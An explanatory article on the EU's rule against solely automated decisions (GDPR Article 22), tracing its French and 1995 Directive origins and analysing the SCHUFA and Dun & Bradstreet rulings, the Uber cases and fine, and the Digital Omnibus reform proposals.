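# The legal prohibition of solely automated decisions and its application to AI

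## Where the rule comes from and what it says

A person applies for a loan on a bank's website. The bank's software compares the answers with a credit record, calculates how likely the applicant is to repay and refuses the loan without any employee looking at the application. European data protection law forbids this unless one of three exceptions applies, and even then the applicant is entitled to certain protections. The rule is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. It covers solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person that an organisation makes without meaningful human involvement, but only if they change the person's rights or contractual status or have a similarly serious effect.

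Data protection law governs what organisations may do with personal data, which is any information about an identifiable human being, called the data subject. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it bears the legal duties. In the loan example, this is the bank. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their ability to repay a loan. The GDPR gives stricter protection to special category data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion.

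Most data protection law governs how organisations collect, store, correct and pass on data. The rule on automated decisions is unusual because it regulates what an organisation does to a person after the data have been processed. In *Minding the machine*, the standard early analysis of the rule's 1995 version, Bygrave (2000) therefore compared it to the administrative law that governs how public bodies make decisions. He expected the rule to matter more for companies than for public bodies, because many countries already gave citizens broad rights of appeal against the state.

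### The French law of 1978

The idea for the rule comes from France. In early 1974 the French press and public reacted sharply to SAFARI, a government project to use a single identifier for each person across all public files. The Prime Minister forbade ministries to link any more files without his permission, and that November a decree gave the Tricot commission six months to propose protections. A later report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, traces the 1978 law to those linked files and to the commission.

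The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) admitted that it had found few actual abuses. It worried about the next stage, when large linked systems would hold records on job-seekers, patients, borrowers and suspects. The commissioners found computers' reputation for never being wrong alarming in itself. A program can process false data or slanted reasoning without any capacity for astonishment, as they put it, and whoever relies on the result has an interest in invoking the machine's authority. One of their examples was a business owner refused credit by a program he knows nothing about, based on data he could not check.

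They thought software could usefully inform and prepare a decision, provided that a person really exercised judgement before settling the matter. They considered it a "démission", an abdication, to leave the assessment of human situations entirely to software. They allowed for decisions that have to be automatic, and saw little danger in payroll files, which apply precise rules to objective facts.

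In one passage, the commissioners discussed the large computer models then coming into use in planning. They observed that the official in charge usually cannot analyze such a model and has only common sense with which to challenge it. Power then shifts to the specialists who built it. This concern goes further than the law that followed, because a ban on full automation would not cover a case where a human decision-maker is present throughout.

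Parliament adopted the final text on 21 December 1977, and it became the law of 6 January 1978. Under the first paragraph of Article 2, as printed in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), a court decision involving an appraisal of human conduct may not have as its basis ("pour fondement") automated processing that yields a profile of the person or of the person's personality. The second paragraph covers administrative and private decisions of the same kind, but prohibits such processing only as the sole basis ("pour seul fondement").

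Article 2 of the 1978 law barred judges from basing a ruling on an automated personality profile, even where other evidence pointed the same way. Public agencies and companies, such as a welfare office or a bank, could use a profile as long as something else also supported the decision. Many summaries describe the law as a ban on decisions based solely on automated processing, which is right for agencies and companies but wrong for courts. Modern editions have a different Article 2 because a 2004 reform gave the number to a provision on the law's scope, as the 2006 consolidation of the JORF's *Loi relative à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1978) records. The distinction between courts and other bodies lasted into the 2018 revision of France's data protection law. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018), which the committee adopted, proposed wording that again barred court decisions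 from being based on automated personality assessments at all, and barred other decisions only from being based on them alone.

Article 3 of the 1978 law gave everyone the right to know and to contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results were held against them. It does not contain the word "sole", so a person could demand the reasoning behind a computer result even when an official had made the final decision. This addresses the Tricot commission's complaint about unknown programs more directly than Article 2 does. Article 31, a precursor to today's rules on special category data, forbade computer storage of data revealing racial origin, union membership, or political, philosophical or religious opinions, unless the person expressly agreed. It too had exceptions, including one for the membership lists of churches and unions.

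### Article 15 of the 1995 Directive

Few countries copied France at first. Bygrave lists only Portugal, in 1991, and Spain, in 1992. The European Community then took up the idea in Directive 95/46/EC, which required each member state to enact matching rules.

The European Commission's first draft, in 1990, followed the French paragraph on administrative and private decisions almost word for word, but dropped the separate, stricter rule for courts. The Commission explained that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose this influence when powerful institutions judge them only by their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that the output of sophisticated software has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Bygrave saw a concern for human dignity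 behind both arguments. In *The right to a human in the loop*, Jones (2017) also studies the role of dignity in European rules on automated decisions.

In its final form, Article 15 required member states to give every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions. Belgium enacted this as a ban and Norway as a right that the person has to invoke, a choice that the Directive left open and that lawyers went on disputing under the GDPR. Bygrave found four conditions in the text, all of which had to be met:

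- **A decision.** Bygrave read this broadly. Calling something a plan or a piece of advice does not take it outside the rule if the organisation is likely to act on it.
- **Legal or significant effects.** The 1992 draft had covered only decisions "adversely affecting" the person. The final text dropped the adverb, though Bygrave still thought that a purely beneficial decision would fall outside. The Commission had regarded sending someone a commercial brochure as too slight to count. Charging one website visitor more than another might be serious enough, in Bygrave's view, and so might an automated test after which no applicant is hired, even though nothing in their lives has changed.
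- **Solely automated processing.** A decision issued in an employee's name still qualifies if nobody actively assessed the computer's result. The Commission's example was an employer who rejects a job-seeker purely on the score of a computerised psychological test.
- **An evaluation of personal aspects**, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

The last condition excluded many automated decisions. Article 15 did not apply when a cash machine refused a withdrawal because the account was empty, since the machine evaluated nothing about the customer's character. Software that refused credit after analysing the customer's payment history met the condition because it evaluated character. Bygrave was less sure about a pension claim that a computer decided on income and assets alone, but thought there were solid grounds for including it.

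There were two main exceptions. A law could authorise the decision if it also protected the person's legitimate interests. A controller could also take such a decision when entering into or performing a contract, provided that the person got what they had asked for or that there were suitable safeguards, such as a chance to put their point of view. The Commission had explained the reasoning in 1992 with the example of a loan. A lender may grant credit on an automatic score, but a bad score calls for a further step, such as a "flesh and blood" study of the application, before the final answer.

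Bygrave objected that people can be harmed even when they get what they asked for. A bank's software may overlook some fact about an applicant's life and offer a loan on worse terms than they would otherwise have received, and the applicant, pleased with the offer, will never know. Someone hired on a psychometric test alone may find the procedure demeaning, or may have been suited to a better post. The objection is a good one, because under the exception the law treated data subjects as having no further interest in how the machine had reached its decision once it granted their request.

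The rule was hardly used. FIDIS, a European research network on identity and information technology, looked for court decisions on Article 15 and found none. Bygrave attributed the rule's limited use partly to its structure, comparing the right to a house of cards that fell if any one of its conditions failed. For example, the rule did not cover a lender whose staff really reviewed each refusal. Neither the Directive nor its drafting history did much to clarify the conditions. He also noted that fully automated decisions of this kind still seemed far from widespread in 2000, but he thought the principle worth keeping for the day when automated profiling became common. The best-known cases have come under the GDPR, with the SCHUFA judgment of 2023 on credit scores and the fine of nearly 825 million euros on Uber in August 2026.

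### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR replaced the Directive and, as a regulation, applies directly in every member state. Its Article 22, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, has four paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 of Article 22 gives data subjects the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The word "similarly", which was not in the Directive, ties the weight of the second kind of effect to that of the first. The reference to profiling replaces the Directive's requirement of an evaluation of personal aspects. Read literally, "including" means that a decision can fall under the rule without profiling. *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (Mendoza and Bygrave, 2017) nonetheless describes Article 22 as a limit on fully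 automated decisions based on profiling, which keeps it close to its predecessor. The difference matters for software that applies a fixed rule, such as an income ceiling for a benefit. The literal reading fits the words better, and the requirement of a serious effect can still exclude trivial cases like the empty bank account.

Paragraph 2 lists the exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and the controller, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the data subject has given explicit consent. Article 15 had no exception for consent. The wording of the contract exception is now narrower, because the decision must be necessary and granting the applicant's request no longer excuses the controller from providing safeguards.

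Paragraph 3 sets the safeguards for decisions based on a contract or consent. The data subject must at least be able to obtain human intervention from the controller, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

Under paragraph 4, a controller relying on any of the exceptions may not base the decision on special category data unless the person has explicitly consented to the use of such data or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

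The GDPR's preamble helps with interpretation but is not binding in the way the articles are. Recital 71, which deals with Article 22, gives two examples of decisions serious enough for the article to apply: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting without any human intervention. Both closely resemble the examples the Commission used in 1992. Unlike Article 22(3), the recital includes an explanation of the decision among the safeguards. It also states that such decisions should not concern a child.

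Article 22 remains in force in the EU. The United Kingdom kept the same wording after leaving the EU but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

| | French law, 1978 (Arts 2 and 3) | Directive 95/46/EC, 1995 (Art. 15) | GDPR, 2016 (Art. 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisions covered** | Court, administrative and private decisions that appraise human conduct | Decisions with legal or significant effects that rest on an evaluation of personal aspects | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
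| **Degree of automation** | Courts: automated profile barred as a basis. Others: barred only as the sole basis | Solely automated | Solely automated, including by profiling |
| **Exceptions** | None in Art. 2 | Contract; authorising law | Necessity for a contract; authorising law; explicit consent |
| **Safeguards** | Right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind any automated result held against the person | Suitable measures, such as a chance to state one's view; none required if a contract request was granted | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest, or the safeguards in the authorising law; limits on special category data |

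## When a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22 applies only when an organisation takes a decision about a person, bases it solely on automated processing, and so causes a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, first interpreted these three conditions on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose scores were at issue. The judgment also settled an old dispute over whether Article 22 is a ban or a right that people have to invoke. The CJEU called it a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has objected.

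### A score can be a decision

SCHUFA sells banks and other businesses information about consumers, including scores for how likely a person is to repay a loan. To calculate a score, it places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. The company disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

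Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act on her complaint, and she appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. The court doubted SCHUFA's defence, because in practice the score normally determined whether a client would contract with someone and on what terms. It asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself a solely automated decision when the client "draws strongly" on it.

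The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself a solely automated decision when lenders rely heavily on the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, so it easily met the second condition, that the decision be based solely on automated processing. The third condition requires a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Here the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

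A bank employee had made the final decision to refuse OQ, and companies had generally assumed that such a last human step kept Article 22 from applying (Noguera, 2024, *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*). The CJEU gave the employee's role little weight because it looked at the earlier step of producing the score, where no human was involved.

It defended this reading by pointing to the gap in protection that would otherwise arise. Someone subject to a solely automated decision may ask the decision-maker for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank made the decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information, and the bank could not provide it because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Treating the score as preparation would therefore let SCHUFA and the bank divide the work so that neither had to give her the information.

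The German Federal Court of Justice had taken a much narrower view in January 2014, in case VI ZR 156/13, which also concerned SCHUFA. Under the German provision that implemented the 1995 Directive, it recognised an automated decision only where the lender relied exclusively on the score, without any further substantive check. The provision did not apply if a person used the score as a basis for their own final decision, so a bank employee who did some checking before signing could take the whole process, from scoring to lending decision, outside the rule. The court also let SCHUFA keep its formula secret. Since 2023, SCHUFA has had to consider how much its clients' decisions depend on the score.

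It is hard for a credit agency to know whether its score counts as a decision. In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot objected that the same score could be a decision when one bank treats it as the only criterion but not when another weighs it among several. Employers and insurers may use the score too. Yet the agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it cannot foresee every later use. As a possible solution, Genicot suggested treating every credit agency score as a decision. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act offers a partial model, since it requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers however others use them.

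The blanket approach would be simple to apply, but it fits the wording of Article 22 badly, because a score no client relies on has no significant effect on anyone. A more modest reply is that an agency sells its scores for a known purpose and can ask its regular clients how they use them. Boardman and Lölfing made the opposite criticism in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. In their experience, agencies' contracts typically tell lenders not to decide on the score alone, so they thought the judgment rested on a questionable premise and should apply narrowly. They are right that the ruling doesn't cover a score with little weight in the final decision. But a contract term is weak evidence that a score has little weight if the lender's staff refuse nearly everyone with a low one.

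### What the German courts and parliament did next

Once Article 22 covers a score, the agency needs one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court thought the only candidate was section 31 of the German Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG), which allowed businesses to use scores if, among other things, they were calculated with a scientifically recognised statistical method and not from address data alone. The court had serious doubts about the section because it regulated only the use of a score, not its creation. The CJEU recorded these doubts but left the Wiesbaden court to resolve them. It added that such a national law may not fix in advance how to balance a company's interests against those of the individual.

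German courts then reached different results. On 26 March 2025, the Bamberg Regional Court barred SCHUFA from producing and passing on a claimant's score by exclusively automated means. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the judges inferred the score's determining role from its commercial use and from banks' letters, while accepting that it need not be the sole reason for a refusal. Nine days later, the Munich II Regional Court found credit scoring lawful. Its *Endurteil v. 04.04.2025* (2025) relied on the legitimate interests of business and took section 31 as proof that parliament considered scoring necessary to protect commerce. Legitimate interests can justify ordinary data processing, but they are not among the exceptions in Article 22, so this argument cannot justify a score on which lenders draw strongly.

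OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled in her favour in November 2025, seven years after she first complained. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the judges found SCHUFA's explanation of her score, 85.96%, inadequate. They ordered the Hesse commissioner to act against the company but let the commissioner choose the measure, according to a summary by the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland.

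The German legislature took more than two years to respond to the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment. In 2024, a government bill before the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, cited the judgment and proposed replacing section 31 with a new section 37a, but it did not become law before the 2025 election. The coalition parties revived the proposal as an addition to a consumer credit bill, and a Bundestag committee described it as a legally secure and more consumer-friendly rule on scoring. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, disputed that the rule was legally secure and objected to the draft's ban on any use of address data, which section 31 had allowed in combination with other data. Parliament adopted section 37a on 17 April 2026, in a form that largely follows the 2024 draft, according to a document of the Bayerischer Landtag, the Bavarian parliament. The Bundesgesetzblatt,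 the official gazette, published the act in May as the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026).

### Human involvement that counts

SCHUFA supplied a score and left the final answer to others. When a bank, employer or platform gives the final answer itself, the dispute is usually about the second condition, whether a person was meaningfully involved. The standard test comes from WP251, guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in February 2018. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If employees routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider all the relevant data.

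The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), opened a consultation on similar requirements in March 2025. According to PPC Land, its draft requires human assessors to have genuine power to overrule the software and to use that power when a case warrants it.

In March 2021, the Amsterdam district court applied the test to Uber, the ride-hailing company, which had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The court accepted Uber's argument that a specialist team had reviewed the software's findings. In a separate case a month later, it ordered Uber to reinstate drivers who had complained that an algorithm had dismissed them without an explanation or a right of appeal, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reported. Uber had not appeared in that case, so the order did little to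 settle what counts as human review.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the March ruling on 4 April 2023. It considered the team's involvement little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown that its employees had really influenced the outcome and nobody had heard the drivers first. On the same day, it ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, and applied Article 22 to automated fraud probability scores for drivers. The CJEU reached a similar conclusion about credit scores eight months later. Under the two Amsterdam rulings, a company whose software has flagged someone has the burden of showing more than that a team handled the case.

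To see how the test works, suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and its software scores each one from 0 to 100. Applicants who score 60 or more get the loan. The other 400 applications go to employees, who can confirm or overturn each refusal. In one case the employees overturn 3 refusals (0.75%), and in another they overturn 150 (37.5%).

Only three reversals in 400 files suggest, but do not prove, that the employees approved the software's decisions without real review. If the bank's records show that one employee spent thirty seconds on each file and saw only the scores, the other 397 refusals are almost certainly solely automated. If the employees instead spent half an hour on each file, read the applicants' income records and explanations, and had the power to approve any loan, the refusals had meaningful human involvement. The employees may have reversed so few because the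 software was good at identifying people who could not afford to repay.

A total of 150 reversals is better evidence of human review, but it isn't proof. The bank may have told its employees to approve anyone who receives their salary through one of its accounts, and 150 of the 400 applicants may meet that condition. An employee who checks only this applies a second fixed rule to the results of the first. Nobody has considered the circumstances of the other 250 applicants, so their refusals are as automated as before.

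The overturn rate describes the whole group, but Article 22 protects each applicant individually. Neither the article nor the 2018 guidelines set a percentage above which human review becomes meaningful, and the CJEU used the phrase "almost all cases" in SCHUFA to describe the evidence, not to set a threshold. An investigator would also want to know how long reviewers spent on a file, what data they saw, and whether they could disagree without getting into trouble. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a guide for employers, recommends collecting this kind of evidence from what reviewers do, because a written procedure shows only what the employer intended. Giving reviewers formal authority may also achieve little if they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong.

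If an outside agency had supplied the score in this example, 397 refusals out of 400 would also suggest that the bank drew strongly on it, and the agency might then have to comply with Article 22 itself. Evidence that the bank's employees had assessed each case independently would weaken the inference that the bank drew strongly on the score, since their assessments could agree with it without depending on it.

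### Serious effects and the Uber fine

The third condition is that the decision has a legal or similarly serious effect. Denying someone a public benefit or cancelling their contract has a legal effect. Under the 2018 guidelines, whether another effect is similarly serious depends on how much the decision changes a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the impact lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Choosing which advertisement someone sees usually falls below this level, while decisions about education or health care can easily reach it.

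In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber EUR 824,990,000, the largest penalty under Article 22 so far, in a case about drivers' earnings. The case began with a complaint from 171 French drivers, made through the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. The AP took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that Uber had unlawfully made solely automated decisions and had failed to inform drivers about them properly. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped both violations.

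The AP objected to temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and to both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. Uber's systems could, for example, suspend a driver for apparently taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the AP objected because there was a "complete absence of human intervention" and because drivers with blocked accounts could not accept rides or earn money through the platform. On these findings, the case is simpler than the one the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided, where Uber could point to a team of reviewers.

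Uber has appealed. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently closed the affected accounts without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the AP's finding on drivers with low ratings. The Next Web expects the appeal to test this factual dispute.

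The point about brief suspensions is a legal one because it concerns how serious the effect is. Losing a few days' income might matter little to someone who drives occasionally, but it could hurt a driver who relies on the platform to pay rent. The guidelines treat duration as relevant but do not require a permanent effect, so the argument may work for only some suspensions.

Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. According to Sterling, the company said it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low customer ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes fraud suspensions, so it is not the total for the period under investigation, which the AP has not published either. A small number of affected drivers could support a lower fine, but it would not make any deactivation lawful. The AP based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was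 about 44.5 billion euros in 2025 according to PPC Land. The fine is roughly 1.85% of that amount, and the legal maximum is 4%.

On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, chose automated decision-making in recruitment as the topic of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. National authorities can choose whether to take part. Those that do will examine tools that screen candidates, including AI tools, for compliance with Article 22 and with applicants' right of access to information about such decisions. They will have to look beyond formal rejections, because software that ranks applicants and hides the lowest from a recruiter's normal view can end an application without anyone having refused it.

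## What the rule permits, and the attempts to loosen it

Under Article 22(2), an organisation can leave a serious decision entirely to software only if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. The contract exception has caused the most argument lately, because the European Commission has proposed to change when a decision counts as "necessary".

### Where the exceptions work and where they fail

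The 2018 guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities interpret necessity fairly strictly. A company cannot rely on the contract exception if another effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal, but it may be able to do so when the volume of cases makes human review impractical. The guidelines give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and uses software to remove the irrelevant ones.

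Many cases are harder. A company with enough staff could have a person take almost any decision, so the exception would be empty if the possibility of human review defeated it. If convenience were enough, the exception would cover nearly everything. For example, a phone company may sell contracts for 10 euros a month. Having an employee spend half an hour on each applicant may cost more than the first month's income, yet the company could still pay for it. The guidelines set no cost above which automation counts as necessary.

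Credit agencies have a further difficulty in relying on the contract exception. Since the SCHUFA judgment, an agency's score can itself be the decision, but the loan applicant is seeking a contract with the bank, not the agency. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", so an agency could argue that the bank's contract is enough. It would still have to show that the contract requires its score, even though the bank could examine the applicant's income records itself.

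An authorising law avoids this problem if it covers the activity in question and contains its own safeguards. Recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose. The Wiesbaden court noted that Germany's old section 31 did not cover the creation of scores. Even if a company fully complies with a national statute, a court can refuse to apply that statute because it conflicts with the GDPR.

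Explicit consent requires an express statement, such as a signed form that describes the automated decision. Under the GDPR's general rules, the person must also give consent freely and with enough information, and can withdraw it at any time. A job applicant who fears that refusing will end the application can hardly consent freely. A lender has a stronger case that consent is free if it offers everyone the choice of an employee's assessment on the same terms. But offering that choice also shows that the lender can manage without full automation, which weakens any claim that automation is necessary for the contract.

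Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for special category data, so the contract exception is rarely enough for a bank whose software uses an applicant's health data. Ordinary data can raise the same problem. In 2022 the CJEU held, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that data count as special category data if they indirectly reveal, for example, a person's sexual orientation. That case did not involve automated decisions, but its reasoning could extend to a credit model that uses first names or postcodes from which one can infer ethnicity.

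### Human review, a hearing and a challenge

Human involvement before a decision can take it outside Article 22. The human intervention in paragraph 3 comes afterwards, when someone asks for a person to review an automated decision they have received. Under the guidelines, this reviewer, too, should have real authority over the result and should consider anything the data subject has added.

The right to express a view matters because software can use only the data it has. An applicant can explain that a missed payment followed a stay in hospital, or a driver can explain that a closed road caused the detour. A person who contests a decision goes further and asks the company to withdraw or replace it. Article 22 does not require an independent appeal body, so the company reviews its own decision. Anyone still dissatisfied has to go to a data protection authority or a court.

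Contesting a decision can take too long to help. The GDPR generally gives a controller a month to respond to a request and allows two more if the request is complex. By then, someone contesting a loan refusal may have lost the flat they wanted to buy, and a suspended driver may have gone weeks without income from the platform. The safeguards are also awkward when a credit agency's score counts as the decision, because the agency's employee can correct the score but can't grant the loan. The applicant may have to persuade the agency first and then the bank.

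### What a company has to explain

Someone who does not know why a decision went against them can say little to challenge it. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR therefore entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. The main ruling on this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

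An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency challenged the order, citing a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. It had told CK that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting", which did not let her understand her score. The ruling became final, but the agency provided nothing more, and Vienna's city authorities, who were responsible for enforcement, decided it had already done enough.

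CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

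The CJEU held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Merely sending a complex formula does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step. The complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it. If the profiling behind CK's refusal differed from what the agency had told her, the agency had to explain how it had reached that different result.

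For profiling, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome. Suppose a lender requires 60 points and an applicant scores 54. The lender could explain that three years at the current address, instead of one, would have added 8 points and led to approval. The applicant could then correct a wrong date or object to the use of address history. But the lender can choose to mention the least embarrassing change, and the applicant may not learn that a slightly higher income would have had the same effect, or that address history counts for more than missed payments.

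The Court also ruled that if a company considers some of the information a trade secret, or if disclosing it would reveal other people's data, the company must submit it to the data protection authority or court. That body weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide proper information. The procedure stops companies from simply refusing, but the person may have to rely on an official's assessment of a formula they never see.

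*Dun & Bradstreet* also largely resolved an academic dispute. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions. Only recital 71, which is not binding, expressly mentions one. They read Article 15 as covering how a system works in general, because the same words appear in Articles 13 and 14, which require companies to provide the information before they have made any decision. Selbst and Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining the system could be separated from explaining the decision, because anyone who knows how a deterministic model works and what data went into it can work out why it produced a given result.

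The CJEU reached the same conclusion as Selbst and Powles by similar reasoning. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result in their case, because they need this to contest a decision. Wachter and her co-authors were right that recital 71 could not create such a right alone, but the Court used the recital to interpret a binding article. The ruling concerns only decisions covered by Article 22(1), so a loan applicant cannot rely on it if an employee refused the loan after a real review. However, the AI Act has a separate right to explanation for some decisions in which people take part.

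### A prohibition or a right to object

Article 22(1) is worded as a "right not to be subject to" certain decisions. The data protection authorities interpreted it in their 2018 guidelines as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni argued in 2021 that it is a right the person has to invoke. The text lends support to his view. Article 22 is in the GDPR's chapter on data subjects' rights, in a section whose heading begins with the right to object. By contrast, the EU directive on police data, adopted on the same day, expressly requires member states to prohibit comparable decisions.

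On Tosoni's reading, a company could let software reject thousands of applicants without breaking any rule until one of them objected. Many applicants would never learn that they could object. If Article 22 is instead a prohibition, the company must qualify for an exception before it makes the first decision, and an authority can penalise it for decisions about people who never complained.

Reading the rule as a prohibition also makes better sense of the safeguards. If the rule instead let everyone object to an automated refusal and get a human decision, the exceptions would achieve little, because the right to human intervention in paragraph 3 would give people much the same thing in the excepted cases. The CJEU sided with the authorities in SCHUFA.

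### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission said the package would cut compliance costs and save 5 billion euros by 2029. That figure covers far more than automated decisions, so it does not show what a change to Article 22 would save.

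The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording, under which a serious decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The reason given in an accompanying recital was greater legal certainty. The Commission left the safeguards and the stricter rule on special category data unchanged.

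EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, and AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission was abandoning a prohibition with limited exceptions. This overstates what the new opening words would have changed. They would have allowed automated decisions only where an exception applied, so such decisions would have remained forbidden everywhere else. The wording would even have undermined Tosoni's argument, because it no longer contained a right that someone would have to invoke. However, a court might have taken the removal of that right as a sign that legislators wanted a more permissive rule.

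The change to the contract exception is more important. Under it, a bank with enough employees to assess every application could still let software refuse people. Under the recital, companies were to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective *automated* methods, so they would no longer have to compare software with human review. Because nearly every loan requires a decision about creditworthiness, the exception could have covered most consumer lending.

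The argument for the amendment is that companies now have to guess how courts will apply the exception. The phone company selling contracts for 10 euros a month cannot know whether a court will expect it to employ reviewers, and a very strict court could make the exception useless. Industry lobbyists welcomed the clarification because it would reduce this uncertainty. But it would do so by removing most of the necessity test. Legislators could instead specify what makes human review impractical, such as the number of applications or the cost of review relative to the value of the contract.

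The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they particularly opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. Ten days later the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, circulated a draft that dropped all the changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this.

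The amendment returned in April in a weaker form. According to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from its Presidency, the revised Article 22 would leave the GDPR's prohibition, its reference to a right and its three exceptions unchanged. Only recital 38 would state that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

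*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the pro-reform law and economics blog Truth on the Market, complained that the Council had moved much of the Commission's package out of binding articles and into recitals and guidance. For Article 22, the move may weaken the reform less than the post suggests. A recital can't override an article, but the word "necessary" in Article 22 is vague enough for a recital to influence its meaning. The CJEU relied on a recital when it recognised the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A recital would therefore give companies a serious argument for automating contract decisions, although the argument might not succeed.

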